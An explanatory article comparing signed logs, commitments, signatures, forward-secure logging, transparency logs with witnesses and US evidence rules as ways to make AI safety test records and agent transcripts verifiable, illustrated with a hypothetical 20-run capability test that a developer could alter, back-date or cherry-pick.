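# Verifiable records for AI governance: signed logs, transparency logs, blockchains, hardware attestation and trusted registries compared

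## Safety records, the parties to them and the ways they can mislead

A safety record is any document or data entry that someone outside an AI developer may rely on for information about an AI system's testing, approval, training, operation or incidents. Examples include test plans and results, release approvals, incident reports, training logs and AI agent transcripts (step-by-step logs of what a model did after receiving tools and a task). Those relying on the records could include regulators, auditors, customers and, if states agree to limit AI, rival governments.

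These readers rarely watch the tests. They receive a file, usually from the developer, and an ordinary file doesn't reliably show when it was written, whether it has been edited since, or whether another file with a worse result exists. Several techniques can help with these problems. Some come from computer security: signed logs, public logs that outsiders can audit, timestamps and blockchains, statements signed by computer chips, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden record has some property without revealing the record. Others rely on much older institutions, such as registries, notaries and auditors. These techniques prove different things and fail in different ways. A record can carry a valid signature and an exact timestamp, sit in an unaltered public log, and still be false because its author wrote down a false result.

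### What the records contain

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sets out in detail what an organisation should record. It starts with the information investigators lack after something goes wrong. In one of its hypothetical cases, a bank puts a chatbot on its website to answer mortgage questions, and months later a customer complains that it steered him to a product that the bank's own underwriters call unsuitable. The bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was live that day, with which prompts and settings, and who approved it. In many companies, those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

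Their remedy is an audit trail, a single chronological record of technical events and human decisions. Software records the technical events automatically, such as the start of a training run, an evaluation with its scores, a deployment, a changed prompt template or a newly opened incident. People enter the decisions, which come in three types. An approval authorises something, such as a release. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or scope. An attestation is a statement that something is in order, such as the licensing of the data or the completeness of an evaluation. Each decision entry includes the owner's name, the reason, the models or deployments covered, any conditions, and pointers to the supporting documents.

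Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, a time, the system and the actor, the event type, the model, dataset and deployment concerned, free-form details, two hashes and an optional signature. The hashes (short fingerprints of data, explained below) link each event to the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library that stores these linked events in a plain text file, one per line, and includes a function that recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. They also suggest stricter profiles for high-risk uses, which, for instance, require every deployment event to have an earlier approval that covers it. An auditor's software can check a rule like that without anyone reading the approvals.

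An audit trail shows the order of events, but investigators still have to determine whether one event caused another.

### The parties

The same four roles appear in every technique, and one organisation can fill several of them. The issuer makes and signs a record. The record-keeper stores records and answers requests for them. The relying party is anyone who wants to check a record before acting on it. The auditor is a relying party with a wider task. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (RFC 9943), defines an auditor as someone who checks that everything in a log is correct and consistent, whereas an ordinary relying party may look at a single entry. An auditor who publishes a signed opinion is also the issuer of that opinion, and its readers have the same questions about it as about any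 other record.

### One record, followed throughout

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a computer network without human help. Before release, its staff have the model attempt this 20 times in a practice network, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *AI Identity*). The developer's rule permits release if the model succeeds in no more than 2 runs. The record gives the model version, the date, the outcome of each run, the total of 2 successes, and the head of safety's approval. A year later, after a break-in, a regulator asks for the record.

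The record can mislead the regulator in six ways, and a different property answers each.

| What went wrong | In the 20-run record | The property that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed it later | The model succeeded in 5 runs; after the break-in an employee turns the 5 into a 2 | **Integrity**: the record is the same as when its issuer made it |
| Someone back-dated it | Staff ran the tests a week after release and dated the record a week before | **Time**: the record existed by the date it bears |
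| Its author denies it, or someone forged it | The head of safety says that she never approved the release, or a colleague approved it in her name | **Origin**: the named issuer made it, and nobody else could have |
| Different readers saw different versions | The regulator receives a file with 2 successes, a large customer a file with none | **Consistency**: every reader sees the same record |
| It was false when made | Staff tested a weaker version of the model, or the scoring script counted successes as failures | **Truth**: what it describes happened as described |
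| Someone left out unfavourable runs | Staff ran three batches of 20 and filed the best | **Completeness**: every record that should exist does exist and has been shown |

A record can be corrected without losing its integrity. Issuers find mistakes, and Birkholz and colleagues expect them to register amended statements about the same item as their view changes. Readers need both versions and the order in which they appeared. An edit that replaces the old version removes this history.

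Disputes about when something happened can depend on a few days. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a mathematician who asked OpenAI when it had first prompted a model in a matter involving his unpublished work. By the mathematician's account, which is only one side's, OpenAI did not answer directly for some time, then agreed that it had done so in the past few days, after information about his work had reached the company. Without an outside record of the date, anyone in his position has to take the company's word. The order of documents also matters in the 20-run test, because a limit of 2 successes means little if someone wrote it down after seeing the result.

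The origin of an AI agent's transcript is harder to establish than that of a memo with a name on it. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures of 21.9% for organisations that treat their agents as having their own identities and 45.6% for those that run them on shared API keys, the secret strings that programs use to access a service. If the agent that attempts the break-in and the agent that scores the attempt share a key, the service's log shows a single caller, and an outsider cannot tell from the key which agent wrote which line.

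Failures of consistency are hard for a single reader to notice, because each copy looks normal until two readers compare theirs. A record-keeper who deliberately shows different readers different versions of a whole log commits a fraud known as a split view, which standards call equivocation.

Integrity, time, origin and consistency concern the file and its history, but truth and completeness depend on what happened in the laboratory, which no calculation on the file alone can establish. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make false statements, deliberately or by accident, and that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. They claim that their architecture holds dishonest issuers accountable, but not that it stops them.

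Honest mistakes in safety records probably deserve as much attention as lies. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians posed First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, to test whether AI systems can write correct proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company at first believed its model had probably solved problem 2, but concluded that the proof was wrong after the official commentary and further outside analysis. A signature on the original assessment would have remained valid even after the company revised it.

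The same page has an example of selection. For some of the problems, OpenAI presents the best of a few attempts, chosen by people, and it concedes that this process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. Because it disclosed the selection, readers can allow for it. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems at a claimed cost of under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent the same sum on without solving them. Without that number, the success rate is unknown even if all ten proofs are correct.

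Staff can raise a model's chance of passing a safety test by running the test several times and filing only the best result. If a model breaks in on one attempt in five, on average, and passes when it succeeds in 2 or fewer of 20 independent runs, its chance of passing is about 21%. If staff run three batches of 20 and file the best, the chance rises to 50%, and with ten batches to 90%. The batch they file is still genuine, correctly dated and properly signed. According to Ojewale and colleagues, an intact audit trail shows the auditor that the timeline is "complete relative to the stored log", so the check doesn't cover runs that never entered the log.

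### Hash, commitment, authentication code, signature

Almost every cryptographic technique for checking records uses some combination of four tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and finding different data with the same fingerprint is infeasible. The hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of the character "2" begins d4735e3a, and that of "3" begins 4e074085. A regulator who noted the hash of the full 20-run record on release day can recompute it a year later, and if one digit in the file has changed, the two hashes will not match. The hash must be stored where people who can edit the file cannot change it. Otherwise, an employee could alter the file and replace the stored hash with one computed from the new version, and the check would pass.

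A commitment lets an issuer fix a record now and reveal it later. The developer might want to fix its result on the day of the test but keep it secret until launch. Publishing the hash of the total would be a poor way to do so: there are only 21 possible totals, from 0 to 20, and a competitor can hash all of them in an instant and see which one matches. So the developer first picks a salt, a long random number *r*, and publishes

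*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*),

where *m* is the record, H the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The competitor can no longer guess, since it would have to guess *r* too. At launch the developer reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c*. The developer cannot swap in a better result, because it would need a different input with the same hash.

Mathematicians already use the idea to settle who was first. The Ramanujan Machine project, which ran a challenge on open conjectures in 2026, lists each submission as a SHA-256 hash with its time to the second and credits accepted proofs in order of submission. A salt matters less there than for a number between 0 and 20, because a whole proof is too long to guess. For First Proof, according to Scientific American, the experts who set the problems uploaded their own solutions before the test, encrypted so that they would be readable only after it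 ended.

A developer can publish 21 commitments, one for each possible total, and later open the one that suits it. A reader therefore has to know that the opened commitment was the only one, which is another case of the completeness problem.

An authentication code protects a message between two parties who share a secret key. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft for the US standards institute NIST, specify the most common construction. From the key *K* and the message *M*, the sender computes a tag

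*T* = H((*K*₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((*K*₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ *M*)).

Here *K*₀ is the key brought to a standard length, opad and ipad are two fixed bit patterns, and ⊕ combines bits one by one. The sender hashes the message together with the key, then hashes the result together with the key again. Suppose the developer sends the regulator "2 successes in 20 runs" with a tag made this way. The regulator, which holds the same key, recomputes the tag and finds that it matches. Someone who knows *K* must have made the tag, and the regulator knows that it did not make it, so the message came from the developer.

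Now suppose the regulator takes the developer to court, and the developer claims that the regulator invented the message. The court cannot decide who is right, because both sides know *K* and either could have computed the tag. Giving the judge the key would only confirm that the tag matches the message. Sönmez Turan and Brandão write that the assurance is "not transferable to third parties". This nearly rules out authentication codes for records that many strangers have to check.

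A digital signature removes the symmetry by using two keys. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), each signatory has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key that anyone may know. The developer's software hashes the 20-run record and computes a signature from the hash and the private key. The regulator, the court, a journalist or a foreign government can check the signature with the public key, but none of them could have produced it, because that requires the private key. The developer can therefore no longer plausibly deny signing the record, a property that cryptographers call non-repudiation.

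NIST writes that a signatory cannot "easily" repudiate a signature. The qualifier is needed because a signature is reliable only if the private key stays private, and a developer can claim, sometimes truthfully, that its key was stolen. If the key is on a server that forty employees can use, a valid signature is evidence that the record was signed at the developer, but little evidence that the head of safety signed it.

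A signature also gives weak protection against the signatory itself. The developer can change the 5 to a 2, put any date it likes on the new file and sign it, and the new signature will be as valid as the old one. Others can detect the change only if somebody kept the earlier version. If a regulator and a customer compare their signed copies and find that they differ, they can prove to anyone that the developer signed both.

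### Two meanings of "attestation"

Writing on this subject uses the word "attestation" in two senses, which Birkholz and colleagues define side by side. In the first, taken from a NIST guide to cloud security, a device signs measurements held securely in hardware, and whoever asked for them checks the signature. In the second, taken from the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, an assessor decides that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met, and issues a statement saying so.

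Both kinds of attestation could accompany the 20-run record. A chip in the test server might sign the hash of the testing software loaded on it, and an outside assessor might sign a letter stating that the developer followed its published test procedure. The chip exercises no judgement, and its signature is no evidence that the software was a good test. The assessor's letter depends on the judgement of a person who could be careless, misled or biased towards the client. A reader can't tell from a phrase such as "attested evaluation" which kind is meant, and so which questions to ask. The attestation events in the audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues are of the assessor's kind, in which a person states, for example, that an evaluation was complete.

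Birkholz and colleagues advise writers to qualify the word "attestation". "Hardware attestation" is the usual name for a chip's signed measurements, and "assessor's statement" is a clear enough name for the word's other meaning.

### What it means to trust someone

To compare checks, it helps to list the parties each one requires its user to trust, meaning those who could defeat the check if they were dishonest, careless or compromised. The definition includes carelessness and compromise because the theft of an honest developer's signing key can do as much damage as a dishonest developer.

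To confirm the origin of the signature on the 20-run record, the regulator has to trust everyone who can use the developer's private key. It also has to trust whoever told it that the public key belongs to the developer, often a certificate authority, which is a company that signs statements linking keys to names. If that company mistakenly links the developer's name to a forger's key, the regulator will accept the forger's signature. The regulator must trust the supplier of the checking software as well. It doesn't have to trust the cloud company that stores the file for this purpose, because that company could delete or withhold the record but could not alter it without the signature failing. It doesn't have to trust other readers either. In the system that Birkholz and colleagues describe, nobody has to trust relying parties or auditors, since they cannot "frame" an issuer for a statement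 it never signed, as long as issuers keep control of their keys.

The list of parties the regulator must trust depends on the property in question. If the regulator wants to know whether the record is true, it must also trust the engineer who built the practice network, whoever wrote the scoring script, and whoever chose which version of the model to test. A claim that some technique "removes the need for trust" is therefore incomplete until its author names the property, and a regulator can rarely establish that a record is true without trusting someone.

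## Signed logs kept by the organisation itself

A developer can protect its records on its own by keeping a signed log, a sequence of entries that each contain the hash of the previous entry and the developer's signature. Separate signed files don't offer the same protection, because an employee can remove one without leaving a gap. The audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues is a log of this kind, although its signatures are optional.

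### Three linked entries

Take three entries from the 20-run test. *r*₁ is the test plan, with its limit of 2 successes. *r*₂ is the result, which in this case was 5 successes. *r*₃ is the release approval, which the head of safety gave anyway. The developer's software computes

*h*₁ = H(*r*₁)

*h*₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *r*₂)

*h*₃ = H(*h*₂ ‖ *r*₃)

and signs each hash as soon as it has computed it. To check the log, the regulator recomputes the three hashes from the entries and checks the three signatures with the developer's public key.

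Suppose an intruder can write to the file but doesn't have the private key. He changes the 5 to a 2, and *r*₂ no longer matches *h*₂. Computing a hash requires no secret, so he replaces *h*₂ and *h*₃ with recomputed values. But he can't sign the new values, and the old signatures don't match them, so the regulator's check fails at the second entry.

The intruder has more success if he deletes the last entry, *r*₃, along with its hash and signature. The two remaining entries still form a valid log, so the regulator could detect the deletion only if it knew from another source that there had been a third.

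Now suppose the person making the edit holds the key. She changes *r*₂, recomputes *h*₂ and *h*₃, and signs both again. Every check passes, because the file is what the software would have produced if the result had been 2 all along. The regulator can detect the change only if someone kept a copy of the old *h*₂ or *h*₃ where she could not alter it. The old *h*₃ is enough, because it depends on all three entries and so differs from the new one. If the regulator also has the old signature, it can show a court that the developer signed two different histories. An old copy of *h*₁ would not help, because the software computed it before *r*₂ existed.

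Formal proofs about such logs don't necessarily cover tampering by the organisation that keeps them. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, defines tamper detection as a game. The attacker can request signed evidence for any events and wins by producing valid evidence for an event they never submitted. Kao proves that winning would require breaking the hash function or the signature scheme. But the attacker never has the signing key, so the theorem doesn't cover the developer, who does. Kao also proves "non-equivocation", which here means only that two different logs cannot end in the same hash. A developer could still show the regulator one log and a customer another, each with its own final hash, without violating this property.

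### A current tool for AI agents

The open-source Python package halo-record, by Brian Kuan, applies the same technique to AI agents. It writes one line to a file for each action an agent takes, such as calling a tool, reading data or requesting approval. It stores hashes and redacted summaries of the inputs instead of the inputs themselves. Each line contains the hash of the previous line, and anyone can recompute the chain without a key or an account.

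The chain has no signatures, so anyone can check or rewrite it without a secret. Kuan's documentation presents checking without a secret as an advantage. In the package's demonstration, the user deletes a line from the file and the report flags the damage. That check would miss the deletion if someone also recomputed all the later hashes.

Kuan admits in his documentation that the log will still pass its checks if an operator removes a bad day's entries and recomputes the hashes, or never records some actions. He also claims there that a chain held by its own operator proves that nobody edited or reordered the entries, but the operator could do either and then recompute the hashes. A reader raised this problem when Kuan, posting as brian_kuan, launched the package in July 2026 in *Show HN* on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Kuan agreed in the discussion that the protection comes from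 publishing hashes on a schedule, so that a customer notices a missed one.

Kuan's remedy is a witness, an outside party that stores the number of records and the latest hash. Another reader objected that no well-known organisation was hosting a witness, and Kuan agreed. In August, Help Net Security's *Halo-record* quoted him as saying that adopters were mostly engineers and security researchers trying the tool. He expects vendors to volunteer because a checkable log helps them close deals.

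Similar tools are appearing quickly. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), a draft internet specification, explicitly claims no novelty in chaining, signing or checking agent records offline, and lists at least four parallel drafts. The log format is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, and finding outsiders to hold the hashes looks harder.

### Keys that the machine destroys after use

An intruder who takes over a logging machine will often find the signing key on it and can then use it as the owner could. Forward security limits the damage because a key stolen today should be useless for rewriting yesterday's entries. Bellare and Yee defined this property for logs in 1997, and Schneier and Kelsey worked out a full protocol in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998).

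It uses authentication codes, which require a shared secret key, in place of signatures. The logging machine starts with a random key *A*₁ and sends a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere. It computes the code for the first entry with *A*₁, then computes

*A*₂ = H(*A*₁)

and overwrites *A*₁ with the result. The second entry uses *A*₂, the third *A*₃, and so on. (The full version adds a fixed label before hashing, and derives a second key from each *A* to encrypt the entry.) An intruder who arrives after the third entry finds only *A*₄. To alter *r*₂ he needs *A*₂, which he could get only by running the hash function backwards. The trusted machine still has *A*₁, so it can compute every later key and check the whole log.

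This also lets the trusted machine detect when an intruder has deleted entries from the end of the log. The intruder can delete *r*₃, but can't forge a replacement without *A*₃. A properly finished log ends with a closing entry, so the machine will detect that it is missing.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that their scheme cannot protect entries written after an intruder takes control of the logging machine, because he can make it write whatever he wants. The entry in progress is also exposed if he takes control before the machine has replaced the key. Nobody will detect a deletion until the logging machine next contacts the trusted machine. If a fast and reliable connection between the two were always available, they would drop the scheme and send each entry to the trusted machine as it is written.

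All of this depends on no copy of the old keys surviving. Schneier and Kelsey list, as one use, a computer whose own operator might want to "rewrite history". But a developer that sets up the logging machine can copy *A*₁ on the first day, or its backup software may copy it by accident. With *A*₁, the developer can compute *A*₂ and *A*₃ at any time, rewrite *r*₂, and produce codes that the trusted machine will accept. The trusted machine would detect this only if it had already received a hash that covered the original entry.

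A second difficulty is that a regulator running the trusted machine also knows *A*₁. Either party could then have produced the codes, so they can't settle a dispute between the regulator and the developer in court. Later designs use forward-secure signatures, which the regulator can't forge, but a developer that kept its first private key can still rewrite the log from the beginning.

Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that separate machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. If two AI developers did this every day, each would hold evidence of what the other's log had contained, and neither could rewrite its own log unnoticed without the other's cooperation.

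### Stolen, revoked and expired keys

When a developer discovers that someone has stolen its signing key, it revokes the key by announcing that others should no longer accept signatures made with it. Anyone checking the log must then decide what to do with records the developer signed before the theft. The date inside a record can't prove that it was signed before the theft, because the thief can write any date.

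Under *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for evidence about individual AI decisions, a developer's records drop to the lowest of three levels of assurance once its key is revoked. At that level, the reader knows only that a record is well formed and its hashes are consistent. Restoring the higher level requires evidence of the time from an independent source, because the developer's own timestamp isn't enough.

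A strict rule, which rejects every record signed with a stolen key, protects readers from the thief's forgeries but also lets the developer disown its own records. If the 20-run result becomes embarrassing, the developer can report its key as stolen, and the result will be rejected along with everything else signed with that key. A lenient rule, which accepts any record dated before the theft, lets the thief back-date forgeries. Outside evidence of when the developer signed each record solves both problems, but a log that the developer keeps alone doesn't provide it.

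Certificate expiry raises the same problem. The certificates that link keys to names are usually valid for a limited period, so a regulator who checks a record a year later may find that the certificate has expired and have to establish that the developer signed while it was valid. Some designs log every key change and revocation, so that the order of entries shows whether a record came before or after the change. This works only if outsiders have copies of the log's hashes, because otherwise whoever holds the key can reorder the entries.

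### Deleted entries and crashes

Cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. Schneier and Kelsey write that preventing deletion requires a medium the keeper cannot overwrite, such as a recordable CD, a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason.

Write-once storage protects the record only from people who can't replace the medium. An employee can't change a 5 recorded on a write-once disk, but a developer who keeps the disk can write a second one that shows a 2 and destroy the first. The regulator gains much more from a disk that an outsider holds. Similarly, the protection from cloud storage with a deletion lock depends on who can lift the lock or close the account.

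Entries can also disappear by accident. Disks are slow, so software often responds to a request first and stores the record afterwards. If the machine crashes in between, the action has happened but its record is lost. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype to measure how much storing the record first slows the system. The prototype checks each AI request against a policy, writes a record of the decision, and returns a signed receipt with the record's sequence number and a flag showing whether the record had reached safe storage.

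Beshane measured the following on one Apple M4 Pro computer running four parallel threads. Both synchronised modes make the operating system write the data to disk before the software responds, but they use different commands to do this.

| What the software does before responding | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy, keeps no record | 0.94 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
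| Signs a record, doesn't wait for storage | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signs a record, waits for the data to be stored | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Signs a record, waits for full synchronisation | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 |

Waiting for the disk cut the rate by a factor of more than 110. Extra threads didn't help, because the software writes entries one at a time to preserve their order. Going from one thread to eight raised the median delay from about 4 milliseconds to 32, while the rate stayed near 243 per second. These figures come from one machine and a simple test policy, so other hardware could give quite different results.

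A limit of 243 records per second per machine would seriously constrain a company that serves millions of customers, but it hardly matters for a safety test. Kuan told Help Net Security that the agent behind the July 2026 intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. At Beshane's slow rate, a machine could safely store that many records in about 72 seconds. A developer who lost entries from a 20-run test would therefore struggle to justify the loss on grounds of speed.

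The receipts are also useful because they leave the developer's hands, and whoever holds one can demand the matching record. If an outside assessor had collected a receipt for each of the 20 runs, the developer could not quietly drop run 7 later. The prototype also stops if it fails to write an entry, and on restart it rejects a log with a missing sequence number. Beshane states that these guarantees do not cover an administrator who replaces the code, keys and log together, someone who restores an older valid copy of the whole log, or a signer who maintains two versions.

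### Electronic logs in US courts

If the dispute over the 20-run record reaches a US federal court, the party offering the log must show that it is what they claim before a judge admits it. Lawyers call this authentication, and it used to require a live witness more often. In Chelsea Manning's court-martial in 2013, the judge required prosecutors to bring the Internet Archive's records custodian from San Francisco to Maryland to testify about a captured web page they wanted to use. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) uses the case to explain Rules 902(13) and 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in December 2017.

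Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system "that produces an accurate result". A qualified person certifies in writing how the system works and that it is accurate, and does not have to appear in court unless the other side disputes this. Under Rule 902(14), a technician certifies that a copy is identical to the original, typically by comparing hashes. Both rules require the party offering the evidence to notify the other side and let them inspect the material.

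An engineer could certify the developer's logging software under the first rule, and a regulator's technician could certify a copy of the log under the second. The technician's certificate confirms that the copy matches the file on the developer's disk that day. If an employee had rewritten the file a month earlier, the copy would match the rewritten file and the certificate would still be correct.

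The opponent can still raise other objections to a certified log, such as hearsay, which broadly means using a statement made outside court to prove that it is true. A time written automatically by a computer isn't hearsay, because no person stated it. The head of safety's note that the results were acceptable is a person's statement, so certification doesn't overcome a hearsay objection to it. This matters mostly when the developer offers its own log in its defence, because the federal rules don't treat a party's own statement as hearsay when its opponent offers it.

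Authorship can also remain in dispute. In *United States v. Browne*, the defendant argued that the evidence didn't link him to a Facebook account under the name "Billy Button". The court relied on his admission to the police, testimony from victims who had met him, and a phone found at his home. A release approval under the head of safety's login might need similar evidence that the head of safety gave it.

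Accuracy is a further problem if an AI model scored the 20 runs. The phrase "produces an accurate result" also appears in the older Rule 901(b)(9), and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the complaint that this rule confuses authenticity with reliability. Furman (2026) notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a party may introduce AI output under Rule 902(13) without an expert, and that the reliability test for expert testimony then doesn't clearly apply. The committee had drafted a Rule 707 to close this gap, but in May 2026 it decided to study the proposal further. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule can't take effect for more than three years.

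### What the regulator can rely on

With only the developer's log and public key, the regulator can detect one of the six problems, a later change to the log, and only if the person who made the change lacked the signing key. The regulator can also tell that someone with access to that key signed the entries, but not whether it was the head of safety. The developer supplies the dates, so the regulator can't confirm them from the log alone. Readers who were given different versions can discover this only by comparing hashes. No check on the log detects a false result or an unrecorded batch of runs.

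The regulator therefore has to trust everyone who has held the signing key at any time since the first entry, along with whoever vouched for the public key and whoever supplied the checking software. Once the regulator has its own copy of *h*₃, it no longer needs to trust the key holders not to change the first three entries.

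## Transparency logs and outside witnesses

An outsider who keeps an old hash of a linked log can detect later changes to the entries it covers. But the check is slow, because confirming that an old entry belongs under the latest hash means working through every entry added since. In a log of a million records, that can take a million hashes. A transparency log reduces this to 20 by arranging the hashes in a tree instead of a chain. Its keeper can prove to a stranger that a record is in the log, and that nobody has changed earlier records, without sending the other records.

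### A tree of eight records

Suppose an outside record-keeper runs a log for several AI developers and holds eight records, *r*₁ to *r*₈. The last one, *r*₈, is the signed record of the 20-run test, with its total of 2 successes. Under the rules that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, give for logs of website certificates, the keeper hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left:

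*L*₁ = H(0 ‖ *r*₁), *L*₂ = H(0 ‖ *r*₂), and so on to *L*₈ = H(0 ‖ *r*₈)

*P*₁ = H(1 ‖ *L*₁ ‖ *L*₂), *P*₂ = H(1 ‖ *L*₃ ‖ *L*₄), *P*₃ = H(1 ‖ *L*₅ ‖ *L*₆), *P*₄ = H(1 ‖ *L*₇ ‖ *L*₈)

*Q*₁ = H(1 ‖ *P*₁ ‖ *P*₂), *Q*₂ = H(1 ‖ *P*₃ ‖ *P*₄)

*R* = H(1 ‖ *Q*₁ ‖ *Q*₂)

The 0 marks the hash of a record and the 1 marks the hash of a pair. Without these markers, someone could pass off two joined hashes as a record. Changing one digit in any of the eight records would change *R*. The keeper signs *R* together with the number of records, 8, to produce the log head.

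Now the regulator wants to know whether *r*₈ is in the log. It has the record and the log head, and the keeper sends it three hashes: *L*₇, *P*₃ and *Q*₁. The regulator computes

*L*₈ = H(0 ‖ *r*₈)

*P*₄ = H(1 ‖ *L*₇ ‖ *L*₈)

*Q*₂ = H(1 ‖ *P*₃ ‖ *P*₄)

*R* = H(1 ‖ *Q*₁ ‖ *Q*₂)

and compares the last value with the one the keeper signed. If they match, *r*₈ is in the tree. This is an inclusion proof. At 32 bytes per hash it takes up 96 bytes, and the regulator never sees the other seven records. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash, so a log of a million records needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

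A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the regulator first looked at the log when it held four records. The head at that time was the hash at the top of the four-record tree, which is *Q*₁. To prove that the eight-record log extends the earlier one, the keeper sends a single hash, *Q*₂:

head at size 4: *Q*₁ = H(1 ‖ *P*₁ ‖ *P*₂)

head at size 8: *R* = H(1 ‖ *Q*₁ ‖ *Q*₂)

The regulator kept *Q*₁ from its first visit, so it only has to compute the second line. If it also kept the four records, it can recompute the first line. If the keeper had altered *r*₂ in the meantime, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash. The keeper would need a replacement for *Q*₂ that still gives the new head when joined to the old *Q*₁, and finding one would mean breaking the hash function.

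Four is a convenient size because the old head survives as a piece of the new tree. If the regulator had first looked at three records, the keeper would have to send four hashes, *L*₃, *L*₄, *P*₁ and *Q*₂, and the regulator would rebuild both heads from them:

head at size 3: H(1 ‖ *P*₁ ‖ *L*₃)

head at size 8: H(1 ‖ H(1 ‖ *P*₁ ‖ H(1 ‖ *L*₃ ‖ *L*₄)) ‖ *Q*₂)

The same *P*₁ and *L*₃ appear in both lines, which shows that the new tree contains the old records. A consistency proof for a log of a million records contains at most 21 hashes, whatever the size of the earlier log.

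### Two readers with two valid proofs

A dishonest keeper can maintain two different trees. Suppose it conspires with the developer to show the regulator a tree in which *r*₈ records 2 successes, and a large customer a tree in which *r*₈ records none. The first seven records are identical. The keeper signs both heads, each with the size 8. Both readers receive the same three hashes, *L*₇, *P*₃ and *Q*₁, as their inclusion proof, and the proof verifies for both. The keeper can also prove to either reader that the log extends an earlier version.

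The keeper then has to maintain both trees permanently, because no consistency proof leads from the regulator's head to a later head of the customer's tree. The two readers can expose the fraud by comparing heads. If the heads have the same size, the keeper's signatures on two different hashes prove misconduct. If the sizes differ, say 8 and 12, the readers can ask the keeper for a consistency proof, which it won't be able to produce. That failure is weaker evidence, because the keeper can blame an outage.

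Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can defeat their checks by showing different readers different views, so readers have to treat it as a trusted third party. They mention "gossip", in which readers pass log heads to one another, but leave it as a research topic. Gossip never became routine, for understandable reasons. The regulator and the customer may not know about each other. A reader who asks about a particular record reveals an interest in it, and an attacker who controls a reader's network connection can block the comparison.

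### Witnesses

A witness compares log heads before any reader sees them. It stores the last head it signed for each log. When a log grows, its keeper sends the witness the new head and a consistency proof from the old one, and the witness signs the new head if the proof is valid. A witness that has signed the regulator's head at size 8 will refuse to sign the customer's, because no consistency proof connects two different heads of the same size. Readers reject any head that lacks enough witness signatures.

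Witnessing a log takes little work. Filippo Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, added a witnessed log to a directory of encryption keys in fewer than 500 lines of code, and collecting the signatures took under a second for each new head. A witness stores one head per log, however large the log grows. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines a witness's signature as a statement that the witness verified the head's consistency. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* stresses that witnesses don't judge the records themselves. For example, if a log lists approved device software, a witness can't tell whether the software is legitimate.

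If readers require *k* signatures from a list of *n* witnesses, a keeper who shows two different views of the log needs *k* signatures on each, or 2*k* in total. Because there are only *n* witnesses, at least 2*k* − *n* of them must sign both views, which an honest witness never does. With 7 witnesses and 5 required signatures, a split needs at least 3 dishonest witnesses, and the log keeps running if any 2 witnesses go offline.

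| Witnesses on the list (*n*) | Signatures required (*k*) | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split (2*k* − *n*) | Witnesses that can be offline (*n* − *k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

A simple majority is a poor choice. If 8 of 15 witnesses must sign, the keeper can show each view to 7 honest witnesses and get the eighth signature on both from a single corrupt one. Niels Möller worked through the problem on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project. He assumed that dishonest witnesses might either sign everything or refuse to sign at all, and found that the requirement has to exceed two-thirds of the witnesses. He also noticed that a 5-of-8 requirement can fail with only 2 dishonest witnesses, because 3 honest witnesses could sign each view and the 2 dishonest ones could sign both.

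The formula assumes that witnesses are independent, but in practice they may not be. Valsorda's directory requires signatures from 2 of its 3 witnesses. TrustFabric, a team at Google, runs one, the VPN company Mullvad runs another, and Geomys, Valsorda's own firm, runs both the third and the directory. The table's first row shows that one dishonest witness is enough to make two views possible, so Geomys could in principle show them without corrupting either outsider. That hardly matters in a demonstration, but a regulator setting rules for safety logs should exclude any witness that the log's keeper controls.

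In some logs, readers check only a few witnesses' signatures, so the service keeps working when a few witnesses are offline. Valsorda gives the example of 3 of 10. Inspectors, who read the whole log, must then regularly see signatures from at least 8 of the 10, because any group of 8 shares at least one witness with any group of 3. The protection fails if the only shared witness is dishonest. Inspectors also need to check the dates on the signatures, or a keeper could hide recent entries by showing them a genuine but old head. Valsorda added this check after his first version.

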